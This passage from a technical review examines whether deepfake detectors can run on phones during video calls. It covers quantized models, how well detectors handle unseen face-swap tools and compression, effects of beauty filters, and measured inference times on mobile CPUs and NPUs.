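All 11 networks lost between 5.0 and 9.2 points on this collection. On DFD, ViT-Base fell from 86.7% to 78.1%. *DeFakeQ* describes such results as keeping about 90% of the original performance. But guessing would score 50%, and ViT-Base kept 77% of its margin over guessing on DFD, while UCF kept 76% on Celeb-DF v2.

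Shrinking ViT-Base from 330 to 31.2 megabytes leaves an average of about three bits per weight. The paper's examples are layers with 4 and 8 bits, but some layers must use fewer than 4 to reach that average. Compressing the model less would probably preserve more accuracy. At about 83 megabytes, for example, every weight could have 8 bits, and many phones could spare that much memory.

The table also suggests starting from ViT-Small. When quantized, it takes up about a third as much memory as DeiT-Tiny at full precision and has a slightly higher AUC (74.0% compared with 73.3%). Starting from ViT-Base instead takes almost four times as much memory and raises the AUC by only 0.7 points.

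A network designed to be small may be more accurate than a larger one compressed heavily to the same size. SFMFNet takes up about 26.6 megabytes at full precision, the same as the quantized LSDA, but its AUC on Celeb-DF v2 is 81.1%, compared with LSDA's 75.3%. The figures come from different laboratories, but their tests were probably similar, because both laboratories trained on FaceForensics++ and reported an AUC of 75.3% for the original UCF on Celeb-DF v2. SFMFNet could also be made smaller with 8-bit weights.

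#### Doubts about the comparison with other methods

*DeFakeQ* claims a large lead over other methods of shrinking a detector, but some of the scores it reports for those methods are hard to believe. The paper defines "accuracy" as AUC, and several of the other methods score well below 50%, which means that they usually rank genuine pictures as more suspicious than fakes. On DFDC, a large collection from a public detection contest, DeiT-Small scored 36.1% after compression with BRECQ, an established quantization method. Reversing its rankings would give 63.9%, more than the 60.0% that *DeFakeQ* reports for its own method.

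BRECQ stored UCF in 22.9 megabytes, a quarter of the original size, which corresponds to 8 bits per weight. UCF's AUC on Celeb-DF v2 fell from 75.3% to 46.1%, which is surprising because a good method usually loses little accuracy at 8 bits. The researchers may have set up the rival methods badly or calculated their scores differently. Other methods in the paper also scored poorly on DFD, where distillation reduced ViT-Base to 46.6% and pruning reduced it to 55.5%. Al Amin and colleagues, however, pruned most of a network's weights with hardly any loss of accuracy.

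The tables show a loss in brackets beside each rival's score, but most of these figures are the gap to *DeFakeQ*'s score, not to the original detector's. The tables are also inconsistent. The quantized Swin-Base, another transformer, has an AUC of 56.0% on DFDC in one table and 65.0% in another.

These problems weaken the claim that the method outperforms others. They matter less for the drop from each original detector to its quantized version, since that comparison doesn't involve the other methods. That drop may still be somewhat understated, because the researchers chose how many pictures to use for the adjustment by comparing results on the test collections. They tried between 64 and 1,024 pictures, and 256 did best, so this choice slightly raises the reported scores.

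#### The measurements on a phone

The researchers also ran a quantized detector on an Android phone, which few studies of this kind do. They report an average latency of 25 milliseconds per frame and a power use of 87 milliwatts. Elsewhere in the paper, they report about 35 milliseconds for the examples in a figure and no more than 50 milliseconds per image for a demonstration video. These times may be consistent, since some images can take longer than the average. Even 50 milliseconds per image allows 20 frames a second, which is fast enough for a detector that checks 15.

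But the paper names neither the phone nor the network that ran on it. This matters because the quantized networks range from 2.2 to 84.8 megabytes, and a recent flagship can be many times faster than a cheap phone. It is also unclear whether the latency includes finding and cropping the face. *DreamLite* (2026), which describes an image generator for phones, gives enough detail for another laboratory to repeat its test. It names two phones, the Xiaomi 14 and the vivo X100, along with their chips, and states that both the weights and the values passed between layers had 8 bits.

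An hour at 87 milliwatts would use less than half a percent of a typical phone battery, which holds about 19 watt-hours. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers measured the power use, so the figure may leave out memory, face detection or the screen.

*DeFakeQ* contrasts its speed with that of an Xception-based detector, which takes 350 milliseconds on a high-end phone chip. It lists that detector at 1.2 billion operations, while Lv and colleagues count about 6 billion for Xception. The two counts may be for different networks or picture sizes, so the 350 milliseconds can't reliably be used to calculate how much time quantization saves.

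The demonstration doesn't measure accuracy on unfamiliar fakes either. Four of the five forgery techniques it used are also in FaceForensics++, the dataset the detectors were trained on. The researchers also did not test poor light or partly covered faces, both of which are common in calls.

### Testing large and small detectors together

None of these studies tests large and small detectors on the same call video and the same named phone. That comparison would show how much less accurate the small detectors are. Researchers could record genuine and face-swapped calls through ordinary apps, on good and bad connections, using swap tools absent from every detector's training data. They could then run Xception, SFMFNet and MobileNetV3-Small on identical face crops, each at full precision, 8 bits and 4 bits.

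Training would also have to be equal, because a small network could otherwise beat a large one because of better training data. For each version, the researchers would need to report the AUC, the share of fakes caught at a fixed false positive rate, and the time per frame, including face detection. If SFMFNet matched Xception on these calls, phone makers would have little reason to compress large detectors. If it fell well behind, the lead Lv and colleagues found would probably be specific to older collections of fakes.

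## Whether detectors recognise new fakes in compressed video

Even large detectors make many mistakes on fakes from tools that were absent from their training data, and compression adds to the mistakes. Giving phones enough memory to run large detectors would therefore not remove either problem.

### Why detectors learn the marks of particular tools

A network learns whatever separates the genuine and fake faces in its training set, which may be a trace left by a single tool. Suppose every fake comes from a tool that generates faces at 128 by 128 pixels and enlarges them, which leaves a slight, even blur. Filters that respond to this blur separate the two groups almost perfectly. Training then has few errors left to correct, and the network may never develop filters for bad seams or mismatched colours. If a newer tool generates faces at 512 by 512 pixels, the blur disappears and the detector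 scores the fakes as genuine.

FaceForensics++ contains fakes made by applying several techniques to the same 1,000 videos, so it can be used to test detectors on a technique they haven't seen. In *Beyond Spatial Frequency*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) held out each of four techniques in turn and trained detectors on the other three. Xception's AUC was 93.9% on the technique called Deepfakes, 86.8% on Face2Face and 79.7% on NeuralTextures, but 51.2% on FaceSwap, which is close to guessing. All the videos came from one collection, so the change of technique probably explains most of the difference.

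Kim and colleagues got better results with a smaller network by measuring change over time. For each pixel, their software takes the brightness in 32 successive frames and calculates how strongly it fluctuates at each speed, from slow drift to rapid flicker. Using these measurements, ResNet-18, which has a little over half as many parameters as Xception, reached 77.7% on FaceSwap. It averaged 90.3% over the four techniques, compared with 77.9% for Xception. When it received only a small square around the left eye, its average rose to 93.2%.

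### Twenty-two ways of making a fake

*Celeb-DF++* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on fakes from a much wider range of tools. The collection has 53,196 fakes and 590 genuine interview videos of 59 celebrities. Of the 22 tools, eight swap faces, seven transfer one person's expressions and movements to another person's face, and seven animate a picture to match a sound recording.

The researchers tested 24 detectors trained on FaceForensics++, averaging each detector's scores over 32 frames per video. The table gives the AUC for eight of these detectors. The last column is the average of the paper's results for the eight face-swap tools.

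| Detector | Parameters | Celeb-DF v2 | Celeb-DF++ | Celeb-DF++, face swaps only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MesoNet | about 28,000 | 53.2% | 48.0% | 49.0% |
| MesoInception | about 29,000 | 70.2% | 68.3% | 66.9% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | about 19 million | 80.8% | 73.8% | 70.0% |
| Xception | about 21 million | 81.6% | 79.1% | 75.9% |
| UCF | about 48 million | 83.7% | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| CLIP | hundreds of millions | 88.2% | 79.2% | 79.0% |
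| ForAda, built on CLIP | hundreds of millions | 95.7% | 75.1% | 87.1% |
| Effort, built on CLIP | hundreds of millions | 93.8% | 85.1% | 85.9% |

MesoNet ranked last of the 24 detectors, scoring slightly worse than guessing, and its variant MesoInception ranked third from last. Both date from 2018, so their age as well as their small size may have contributed to these results. Whatever the reason, neither looks like a safe choice for a phone.

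Among the larger networks, more parameters do not reliably raise AUC. UCF has more than twice as many parameters as Xception but a lower AUC. ForAda and Effort both adapt CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI, yet their AUCs differ by ten points. ForAda's AUC falls from 95.7% on Celeb-DF v2 to 75.1% on Celeb-DF++. Both collections use the same genuine videos, so the new fakes must account for the drop.

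The last column is more relevant to calls. ForAda averages 87.1% on face swaps and only 68.8% on the other 14 tools, so most of its loss comes from fakes of a different type. On face swaps, the detectors built on CLIP lead Xception by about ten points, which is a real advantage for large models but isn't enough for every tool. On SimSwap, one of the eight face-swap tools, ForAda scored 75.3%, Effort 72.0% and Xception 55.2%. The 24 detectors averaged 58.4% on SimSwap, compared with 82.0% on InSwapper, the fast program that Luo and colleagues timed.

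The training data can matter as much as the network. Li and colleagues retrained eight of the detectors on the older Celeb-DF collection, whose fakes all come from one face-swap method. Effort's AUC on InSwapper rose from 90.2% to 97.1%, while Xception's fell from 88.1% to 70.8%. This is probably because Effort leaves most of what CLIP has learned unchanged, whereas training on a single method can fit all of Xception to that method's marks. Effort may also have improved partly because the genuine videos in training and testing now came from the same collection.

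### When the whole picture is synthetic

Newer detectors have done better on Celeb-DF++. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested nine detectors trained on FaceForensics++. The best, DFD-FCG, reached 94.3%, and the full version of Kim and colleagues' detector came second with 92.3%. Both analyse several frames together.

The researchers then tested the same nine detectors on 2,420 clips from seven recent video generators and 271 genuine clips. Each clip shows one person speaking for five seconds, and the entire scene is generated in the fakes. DFD-FCG's AUC fell to 49.8%. GenD-PE, a detector that analyses each frame separately, had the highest AUC, at 69.7%.

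These generators are far too slow for a live call. The fastest of the three open ones took about three minutes to make a clip on an H200, a data-centre processor. But a fraudster can prepare fake video before a meeting, as police believed happened in Hong Kong. Runway's service can also already animate a whole picture during a conversation.

Retraining on newer fakes improved detection, but only for some generators. When Shykula and colleagues trained GenD-PE on clips from HunyuanVideo, an open generator, its AUC rose from 66.5% to 96.8% on clips from Grok Imagine and from 76.6% to 95.6% on clips from Google's Veo, but stayed at about 70% on clips from Kling. Training on clips from LTX, another open generator, lowered the average AUC across all generators. A company updating its detector therefore can't assume that every recent set of fakes will improve it.

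DFD-FCG's high score on Celeb-DF++ also calls for some caution. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026) finds that DFD-FCG and another video detector both flag fakes from this collection less often when the lips move more. Both seem to have learned a shortcut that associates small mouth movements with fakes. On a call, such a detector might be more likely to flag a genuine person who is listening than a fraudster who is talking.

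People make different mistakes from detectors. Shykula and colleagues also showed volunteers muted five-second clips from Celeb-DF++. The volunteers recognised 49 of 52 clips made with LivePortrait, which animates a face with someone else's movements, but only 20 of 46 made with InSwapper. The 24 detectors in the earlier test averaged 59.5% on LivePortrait and 82.0% on InSwapper. There were few answers from volunteers, but the results suggest that a detector could be most useful against fast face swaps like InSwapper's, which suit live calls.

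### Fakes that circulated online

Researchers made all of these fakes themselves. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) instead collects material from 2024 that people found on social media or submitted to a detection service. It contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. The AUC of open-source detectors was 50% lower on its videos than on earlier test collections, a drop that would leave even a nearly perfect detector at about the level of guessing. Commercial detectors did better, but according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, none reached 90% accuracy. Human forensic analysts were still more accurate.

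*Fit for Purpose?* (2025) reports similar results for political deepfakes. It tests twelve academic detectors and several from a US government research programme. The best AUC on videos was 73.67%. The government detectors did worse than the academic ones, perhaps because the programme had ended and nobody was updating them.

Two other studies use purpose-made fakes to imitate real conditions. For *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) produced more than 500,000 still images with recent tools. Fewer than half of the detectors they tested had an AUC above 60%, and ordinary JPEG compression or image enhancement could lower the results considerably. *Towards Real-World Deepfake Detection* (2025) presents 60,000 images and 1,000 videos made with specially written algorithms, then simulates sharing them on social networks. It also concludes that existing detectors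 have limited practical use.

Poor training settings explain some of these failures. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) raised an open-source method's accuracy on the still images in Deepfake-Eval-2024 from 63% to 81% by choosing better training settings. This was one percentage point below the best commercial detector. They have not shown that the same is possible for video.

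Live fakes may be easier to detect than those posted on social media, because live face-swapping software has only a few hundredths of a second to produce each frame and cannot redo it. Someone making a clip to post can spend hours on it and publish only the best attempt. But calls may compress video more heavily than video sites do, which could make fakes harder to detect.

### What compression does to the evidence

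Compression removes some traces of a face swap, and retraining a detector can't recover them. Other traces remain, but compression also changes how every face looks, so the patterns a detector learned from clean video no longer fit. Retraining can adapt the detector to that change.

H.264, a widely used video codec, has a compression setting, the constant rate factor (CRF). A higher CRF means coarser rounding and a smaller file. Li and colleagues compressed their test videos at two CRF levels and ran the eight detectors they had retrained on Celeb-DF. The average AUC was 72.1% without the extra compression, 69.9% at CRF 35 and 62.4% at CRF 45. Effort, the best of the eight, fell from 84.4% to 79.2% and then to 70.7%. It still scored highest at both levels, but its AUC fell by more than the average.

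#### A detector based on changes in identity

*Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads from Facial Biometric Anomalies* (Norman and Farid, 2025) gives a clear example of damage that retraining can repair. The method uses ArcFace, a face-recognition network that turns each picture of a face into 512 numbers. Two pictures of the same person usually give similar numbers. In a face swap, the numbers can vary too much from frame to frame because the software fits one person's face onto another's imperfectly, or too little because it fails to reproduce complex expressions.

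The method compares every frame with every other frame and summarises the similarities in nine statistics, such as their average and spread. A classifier made of small decision trees then labels the video as genuine or fake. On swaps made with FaceFusion, it was 96.6% accurate with 5,000 frames (about 166 seconds of video) and 89.5% accurate with 500 frames (about 17 seconds).

Accuracy was still 93.1% when the resolution was reduced to a quarter of the original. But cutting the bitrate, the amount of data per second, to 75% of the original lowered accuracy to 71.6%, and cutting it to 25% lowered accuracy to 66.2%. A classifier trained on samples from all the bitrates reached 94.9%, so the lower bitrates had shifted the statistics without removing the differences between genuine and swapped faces.

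The paper reports the same 94.9% for a classifier trained on all of its data, including other kinds of fake, so the two results may come from one model. The test sets for the compression results and the main result had only 14 to 37 items, so a single error could change a figure by several points.

The method was less reliable with unfamiliar fakes. On face swaps made in FaceFusion's live mode, a classifier trained on the program's ordinary output was 82.4% accurate, and one trained on output with an added enhancement step reached 85.6%. On the Celeb-DF v2 dataset, a classifier trained on FaceFusion output was 48.3% accurate, compared with 99.1% for one trained on Celeb-DF v2 itself.

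#### Frequency analysis or better training data

Many researchers respond to compression by adding frequency analysis. A network that generates a face builds it by repeatedly enlarging smaller maps, which can leave regular patterns. These patterns may be clearer when software separates the picture into coarse and fine waves. Aliyev and Rustamov tested this idea on EfficientNet-B0, a CNN with 4.0 million parameters. They added one branch that measures the strength of the waves in small blocks of the picture and another that measures how the waves line up. These branches and some related parts increased the detector's size to 12 million parameters.

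At CRF 40 (heavy compression), the larger detector had an AUC of 92.2%, and the plain network had 95.9%. The researchers then checked their experiment and found several errors that had put the larger detector at a disadvantage. One was that its main network had been trained in steps 20 times smaller than the plain network's. When both used the same training settings, each averaged about 95.6% over three runs. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 1.7 points or more, so the larger detector may still have a smaller advantage.

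Training the plain network on uncompressed video and five levels of H.264 compression raised its AUC at CRF 40 by 9.75 points compared with training on lightly compressed video alone. The network kept about 88% of that gain when the heaviest level was left out. Some developers use JPEG compression as a convenient substitute for a video codec. In this study, training on real H.264 video gave a result 7.48 points higher than training on JPEG versions of the same frames with the same average error.

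Xception has five times as many parameters as EfficientNet-B0 but was only slightly more accurate. After training on all the compression levels, it scored 96.3% at CRF 40, 0.4 points more than EfficientNet-B0 in a comparable run. On Celeb-DF v2, whose fakes neither network had seen in training, Xception scored 70.2% and EfficientNet-B0 averaged 68.6%. Both networks scored more than 25 points lower on these unfamiliar fakes, a much larger difference than the gap of less than two points between them.

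Training on compressed video did not help on every dataset. On 1,000 videos from DFDC, a public detection contest's dataset, the network trained on many compression levels scored 11.68 points lower than the one trained only on lightly compressed video. This analysis was exploratory, and Aliyev and Rustamov limit their positive result to videos derived from FaceForensics++. Perhaps the network relied on features that survive compression but are specific to FaceForensics++. A developer would therefore need to train on many sources of fakes as well as many levels of compression.

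### How a call differs from a compressed file

Aliyev and Rustamov encoded each training file at one fixed quality setting, but a call app adjusts quality to the available bandwidth, so it can change from one second to the next. If the app drops from 1280 by 720 pixels to 320 by 180, a face that was 300 by 400 shrinks to 75 by 100. The detector then enlarges a blurred crop, and it averages scores from before and after the change in the same window, even though they may not be comparable.

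Calls also lose packets, unlike stored files. Since most blocks depend on an earlier frame, one missing packet can freeze or smear part of a genuine face until the sender transmits a fresh copy. A detector that looks for flicker could mistake the sudden correction for a fault in a face swap. Discarding damaged frames would avoid this, but on a bad connection it might leave too few frames to judge.

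Many callers alter their own picture with beauty filters, which smooth the skin and remove fine texture that a detector may use. Concas, La Cava and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Beauty*, applied increasingly strong smoothing to pictures from Celeb-DF and tested two CNNs without changing their thresholds.

| Network | Smoothing | Genuine faces flagged | Fakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | None | 22.4% | 22.3% |
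| AlexNet | Strongest | 57.0% | 8.0% |
| VGG19 | None | 30.2% | 30.1% |
| VGG19 | Strongest | 25.0% | 48.4% |

Smoothing made AlexNet misclassify genuine faces as fake, but it made VGG19 misclassify fakes as genuine, so a fraudster could evade VGG19 with an ordinary filter. Both networks are more than ten years old and were not very accurate even without smoothing, so these exact figures won't apply to a current detector. But because the two networks responded in opposite ways, a developer can't predict a filter's effect without testing it.

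Background filters could cause false warnings in a different way. The software cuts the caller out of the picture and places them in front of a blurred or artificial scene, which creates a sharp edge around the hair and ears. If a detector crops the face with a generous margin, the crop would include this edge, close to where a face swap leaves its seam. Concas and colleagues tested only smoothing, so they didn't measure how often a background filter would cause a false warning.

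### A test on two-person conversations

Kohler and colleagues tested their gaze check under conditions closer to those of a real call. They needed to record the sound, video and screen together. No call program they tried could save all three, so they wrote their own.

Fifty-one volunteers each talked with a member of the research team, usually for about 11 minutes, and the final collection includes 47 of them. The researchers later made two fake versions of each recording, one with DeepFaceLive and one with FaceShifter, which needs only one picture of the person being impersonated.

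The software estimates where on the screen the caller is looking and measures that point's distance and direction from six points on the other person's face. It also accounts for who is speaking, because people usually look at the other person's face more when listening. A small CNN then classifies one minute of conversation at a time.

The detector was 82% accurate when trained and tested on fakes from both tools, 99% with FaceShifter alone and 73% with DeepFaceLive alone. Each conversation supplied one genuine and two fake versions, so a program that always answered "fake" would have scored about 67%, only 15 points below the detector's overall accuracy.

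Kohler and colleagues think FaceShifter was easy to detect because it often fails to reproduce the gaze of someone looking away from the camera. DeepFaceLive uses a separate model for each impersonated person and follows the eyes better. How well even a method based on human behaviour works therefore depends heavily on the tool that made the fake.

The test was also easier than a real call because the swapped faces seem never to have passed through a call's compression. The program saved each volunteer's video on the volunteer's computer, at 1920 by 1080 pixels, and the researchers made the fakes from those files. Even so, the estimated gaze point was wrong by about 42 millimetres on average. Slight glare on glasses made the estimates useless, so the researchers added lamps to prevent it. They also warn that the detector could wrongly flag people with a squint or unusual eye contact, because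 they had not made sure to include such people in the study.

### The missing test

Speech researchers already test deepfake detectors under call conditions. *Benchmarking Audio Deepfake Detection Robustness in Real-world Communication Scenarios* (2025) puts fake speech through six codecs and removes up to 20% of the packets. *RTCFake* (2026) contains 600 hours of speech sent through widely used communication platforms, so it includes the effects of each platform's own noise suppression and echo cancellation, which outsiders can't easily simulate.

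There seems to be no public equivalent for video. *VC-1K* (2026), a collection of call videos published in November, states that no earlier public test set accurately represented video from calls, especially of users' faces. It records the device, lighting, movement and resolution for each video. It is designed to test codecs and picture enhancement. It could supply the genuine videos for a deepfake test, but someone would still have to add the fakes.

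The small gesture experiment in *Not All Challenges Are Equal* is probably the closest to such a test. Even when the volunteers held still, UCF scored at least ten points higher against both live tools than its 74.6% average on the face swaps in Celeb-DF++. This gives some hope that live swaps are easier to detect than prepared ones.

A larger version would record the video both as it enters the call app and as it reaches the other side. Running one detector on both recordings would show how much the call itself reduces its accuracy. The volunteers would also need to repeat their calls with beauty and background filters on, with and without a face swap. If the detector worked on the video entering the app but failed on the video at the other end, developers should train it on more recordings of calls. If it failed on both, they should train it on newer fakes.

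## Whether a phone or laptop can keep up during a call

A detector runs on the same phone or laptop as the call it is checking. It must not make the video stutter, and it must warn the user before they send any money. People often confuse these two requirements.

To examine every frame of a call at 30 frames a second, a detector has to process each one within 33 milliseconds. Few users need every frame checked, because a fraudster usually talks for a while before asking for a transfer, so a warning after five or ten seconds can still come in time. Honor's check takes about six seconds. A detector that needs 22 milliseconds per frame and examines two frames a second would be busy for 44 milliseconds of every second. If it averaged its scores over ten frames, it would produce its first full result after about five seconds.

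| Frames examined per second | Frames averaged | First full verdict | Processing per second of video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 s | 44 ms |
| 2 | 10 | 5 s | 44 ms |
| 15 | 10 | 0.7 s | 330 ms |
| 15 | 75 | 5 s | 330 ms |
| 30 | 10 | 0.3 s | 660 ms |

The frame rate alone determines the load, since a longer window only means averaging more stored scores. But examining more frames doesn't always improve the verdict. Two frames taken 33 milliseconds apart are almost the same picture, so the detector tends to make the same mistake on both. If the errors on n frames have a correlation of r with each other, averaging them helps only as much as averaging this many frames with unrelated errors:

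n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If a detector has an AUC of 80% on single frames and its scores follow bell curves, averaging ten frames with unrelated errors would raise the AUC to 99.6%. If the ten frames come from a third of a second and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the AUC rises only to 81%. If they are spread over five seconds and the correlation is 0.5, it rises to 87%. At that correlation, averaging more frames could never raise it above 88%, because every frame shows the same face in the same lighting. The correlations are guesses, but they show why a few frames spread over several seconds can improve accuracy more than many frames in quick succession.

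A detector that examines few frames can miss a brief flaw. If a hand crossing the face disrupts a swap for 0.2 seconds, a detector that examines two frames a second has a 40% chance of examining a frame that shows the flaw, while one that examines 15 gets about three such frames. Detectors that look for flicker need closely spaced frames. Kim and colleagues' method needs 32 successive frames, about a second of video, so a phone would have to analyse short bursts, perhaps one every ten seconds.

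### What papers mean by "real time"

Many researchers call a detector real-time after timing it on a powerful graphics card. The "real-time case study" in *A Hybrid Deep Learning and Forensic Approach for Robust Deepfake Detection* used an NVIDIA T4 server graphics card and ten-second clips at eight frames a second. Xie and Luo didn't time SFake on a phone either. Lv and colleagues didn't time SFMFNet at all, though their paper's title includes "real-time".

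These methods may be fast enough on a phone, but their speed there is unknown except in a few cases. *DeFakeQ*, for example, reports 25 milliseconds on an unnamed Android phone. Better documented phone timings come from research on other subjects.

### Times measured on phones

*Deep Learning-Based Meat Freshness Detection with Segmentation and OOD-Aware Classification* (Bramantyo, Faridi and colleagues, 2026) reports useful timings for five general-purpose networks on a Samsung Galaxy A55, a mid-range phone. The networks were trained to tell fresh meat from spoiled meat. They processed pictures of 224 by 224 pixels and used full 32-bit numbers. The last two columns of the table show the measured times multiplied by the number of frames examined.

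| Network | Time per picture | Processing per second at 2 frames/s | Processing per second at 15 frames/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Small | 6.36 ms | 13 ms | 95 ms |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 17.21 ms | 34 ms | 258 ms |
| ResNet-50 | 76.92 ms | 154 ms | 1,154 ms |
| Swin-T | 108.17 ms | 216 ms | 1,623 ms |
| ViT-B/16 | 462.75 ms | 926 ms | 6,941 ms |

The accuracy figures apply only to classifying meat, but the times should be about the same for face crops of the same size, because a network performs the same multiplications whatever the picture shows. A deepfake detector needs one output instead of the meat classifier's four, but the final layers account for at most about 1% of the computation.

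The phone would fall behind on any entry above 1,000 milliseconds. At 15 frames a second, only the two smallest networks keep up. At two frames a second, all five do, although ViT-B/16 would occupy the processor almost constantly.

EfficientNet-B0 looks like a good compromise. In Aliyev and Rustamov's tests, its AUC on unfamiliar fakes was within two points of Xception's. The detectors that did best on face swaps in Celeb-DF++ would be much harder to run on this phone. They use versions of CLIP with hundreds of millions of parameters, compared with 86 million for ViT-B/16, so they would probably need well over a second per frame.

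#### Faster phones and neural processors

On an expensive phone, the same kinds of network run many times faster. In *ExecuTorch*, Nachin, Desai and colleagues (2026) present software, developed mainly at Meta, for running neural networks on phones and other devices. They timed four networks on three recent phones. The Samsung and Google phones used 8-bit numbers, while the iPhone used 16-bit numbers and automatically selected which of its processors to use.

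| Network | Galaxy S25 Ultra, CPU | Galaxy S25 Ultra, NPU | Pixel 9 Pro XL, CPU | iPhone 15 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 0.51 ms | 0.24 ms | 1.04 ms | 0.40 ms |
| ResNet-50 | 4.95 ms | 0.55 ms | 11.01 ms | 1.60 ms |
| Swin-T | 23.06 ms | 3.38 ms | 37.91 ms | 8.70 ms |
| ViT | 64.97 ms | 3.81 ms | 80.45 ms | 10.55 ms |

ResNet-50 ran about 140 times faster on the S25 Ultra's NPU than on the Galaxy A55. The speedup came partly from the better chip and partly from using 8-bit numbers and different software.

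Judging by the NPU times, phones may be able to run large detectors as well as small ones. If ViT takes under 4 milliseconds, a CLIP-based detector several times as large might take around 20, which is fast enough even for 30 frames a second. It would need a few hundred megabytes of memory at 8 bits per weight, and it would have to be tested after quantization to make sure it still recognised fakes. On the newest phones, accuracy on new fakes may therefore limit detection more than computing power does.

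Most people have phones that are slower than flagships. In *Smart at what cost?* (2021), researchers ran neural networks from real apps on phones in several price classes. On average, the low-end Galaxy A20 was 3.4 times slower than that year's flagship, the S21, and the mid-range A70 was 1.5 times slower. A developer who wants to protect everyone has to design for phones like the A20 or offer several versions of the detector.

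### Why counting operations is a poor guide to speed

Papers on small detectors often report MACs instead of time, but the two are only loosely related. ResNet-50 needs about 4.1 billion MACs per picture, almost 70 times as many as MobileNetV3-Small's roughly 60 million, but it took only 12 times as long on the Galaxy A55. Swin-T needs about a tenth more MACs than ResNet-50 but took 41% longer on the A55 and six times as long on the S25 Ultra's NPU.

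One reason is that a processor also has to read numbers from memory and write results back. In a depthwise separable layer with 128 input maps, 128 output maps and 784 positions, the three-by-three filters perform only about 4.5 MACs for each number read or written, while the one-by-one filters that follow perform about 59. The three-by-three step therefore saves a lot of arithmetic but can leave the multipliers idle while data is fetched.

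Even networks built from the same parts can run at different speeds. In *LETI* (2020), researchers timed thousands of small networks on the graphics processor of a Huawei phone chip. Among networks with about 3.5 billion operations, the same number of blocks and the same types of layer, some took more than twice as long as others. *Smart at what cost?* adds that speed can also differ between phones with the same chip, depending on their software and how well they shed heat. A developer therefore has to time a detector on actual phones.

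### CPU, GPU and NPU

A phone's chip contains several processors, and according to *MLPerf Mobile Inference Benchmark* (2020), any of them can run a neural network. The CPU has a few fast cores that can perform any operation. The GPU, designed for graphics, has many simple units that apply the same operation to lots of numbers at once. The NPU has dense blocks of circuits that multiply and add, usually with small whole numbers, but it can perform only certain operations.

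The GPU isn't always faster than the CPU. On the S25 Ultra, ExecuTorch took 2.20 milliseconds to run MobileNetV3 on the GPU, four times as long as on the CPU. The GPU was slower partly because it used 16-bit numbers while the CPU used 8-bit ones, and partly because a small network doesn't involve enough computation to occupy the GPU's many processing units.

The NPU is the best choice if it supports every operation in the network. If it doesn't, the software has to divide the work. *When NPUs Are Not Always Faster* (Li, Qi and Chen, 2026) describes how software running language models sends supported operations to the NPU and the rest to the CPU. At each switch, one processor may have to wait for the other, and the software may have to copy data between them.

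The loss can be larger than the gain from using the NPU. Nachin and colleagues also ran MobileNetV3 with ONNX Runtime, a rival program, which gave the NPU only a small part of the network. It took 7.78 milliseconds, compared with 1.21 milliseconds when it used the CPU alone. *Mobile Foundation Model as Firmware* (2023) tested typical mobile networks on a Pixel 7 Pro. Only 8% ran entirely on the NPU. Another 49% needed the NPU and CPU together, which made them slower than on the GPU. The rest could not be converted or failed to run. The S25 Ultra results suggest that support has improved since then, at least for well-known networks and carefully matched software.

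Deepfake detectors often contain unusual operations that an NPU may not support, such as SFMFNet's wavelet transform or Kim and colleagues' measurement of flicker. MobileNetV3, by contrast, uses mostly standard operations. A developer might do better with a slightly less accurate network that runs entirely on the NPU.

Phone makers such as Honor have an advantage over independent developers because they know which chip is in each of their phones and can adapt a detector to it. An independent developer has to support NPUs from Qualcomm, MediaTek, Samsung and others, and Nachin and colleagues warn that this may require a separate model file for each type of chip.

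### The work around the network

The phone times above measure only how long the network takes to process a prepared face crop. A detector also has to find the face, copy the frame to the right processor, crop it and resize it.

In *Benchmarking Vendor-Guided Optimizations on Edge NPUs*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much time the steps before and after running a model can add, using small computer boards rather than phones. On a board called Regulus, the NPU took 5.3 milliseconds to run ResNet-50, but the whole process, from loading the image to the final answer, took 34.2 milliseconds. The difference would probably be smaller in a call, because their software had to open a JPEG file for each image, while a call app has already decoded the frame.

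Better software around the neural network can save more time than a faster NPU. Among three NPUs that Jo and colleagues attached to the same type of computer, the DX-M1 was the slowest at running ResNet-50, at 11.4 milliseconds, but it was the fastest from start to finish, at 7.2 milliseconds, when the manufacturer's software handled the whole process. Using the manufacturer's software shortened the process in all 12 combinations of NPU and task they tested, but accuracy was lower than with the basic setup in eight of them.

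*AI Tax* (2020) describes a face-recognition system in a data centre, where neural networks accounted for 55.2% of the processing and resizing for 17.8%. Copying frames is less of a problem at low frame rates. A decoded frame of 1280 by 720 pixels is about 1.4 megabytes in the format that codecs normally use, so copying two frames a second moves under 3 megabytes a second, which is very little for a modern phone.

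A test in *RTFVE* (Jois, DiLillo and Storer, 2026) comes closer to a complete detector. The program tested improves blurry faces in compressed video. Much like a small detector, it finds the face, crops it to 256 by 256 pixels and runs a network, which has only 190,000 parameters. On the CPU of a laptop from about 2018, it processed 24.85 frames a second, or about 40 milliseconds per frame, including the time to find the face. At two frames a second, similar work would keep the processor busy for about 80 milliseconds of every second. The program saves time by reusing information from a few sharp reference pictures of the same person. When it recalculated this information for every frame, it slowed to 19 frames a second.

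Group calls increase the work because each face needs its own pass through the network. With eight faces at two frames a second, the Galaxy A55 would need about 100 milliseconds of processing per second of the call for MobileNetV3-Small, 275 for EfficientNet-B0 and 1,230 for ResNet-50, so ResNet-50 would fall behind. The detector could check the faces in turn, but each result would take longer. With ResNet-50 and one crop every half second, checking ten frames per person would take 40 seconds.

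### What the call itself uses

A video call already keeps a phone's processor busy. *Can You See Me Now?* (2021) measured Zoom, Webex and Meet on two Samsung phones. On the cheaper one, the J3, each app used the equivalent of about two full CPU cores just to show incoming video. Turning on the phone's own camera added half a core on the J3 and a whole core on the more expensive S10, whose camera produces larger pictures.

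Most current phones have dedicated circuits for compressing and decompressing video, so the codec may leave much of the CPU free. But those circuits share memory and a battery with the detector, and they also heat the phone. Background effects compete with the detector more directly. To blur a room, the app runs a neural network on each outgoing frame to separate the person from the background. If that network and the detector both use the NPU, one has to wait for the other.

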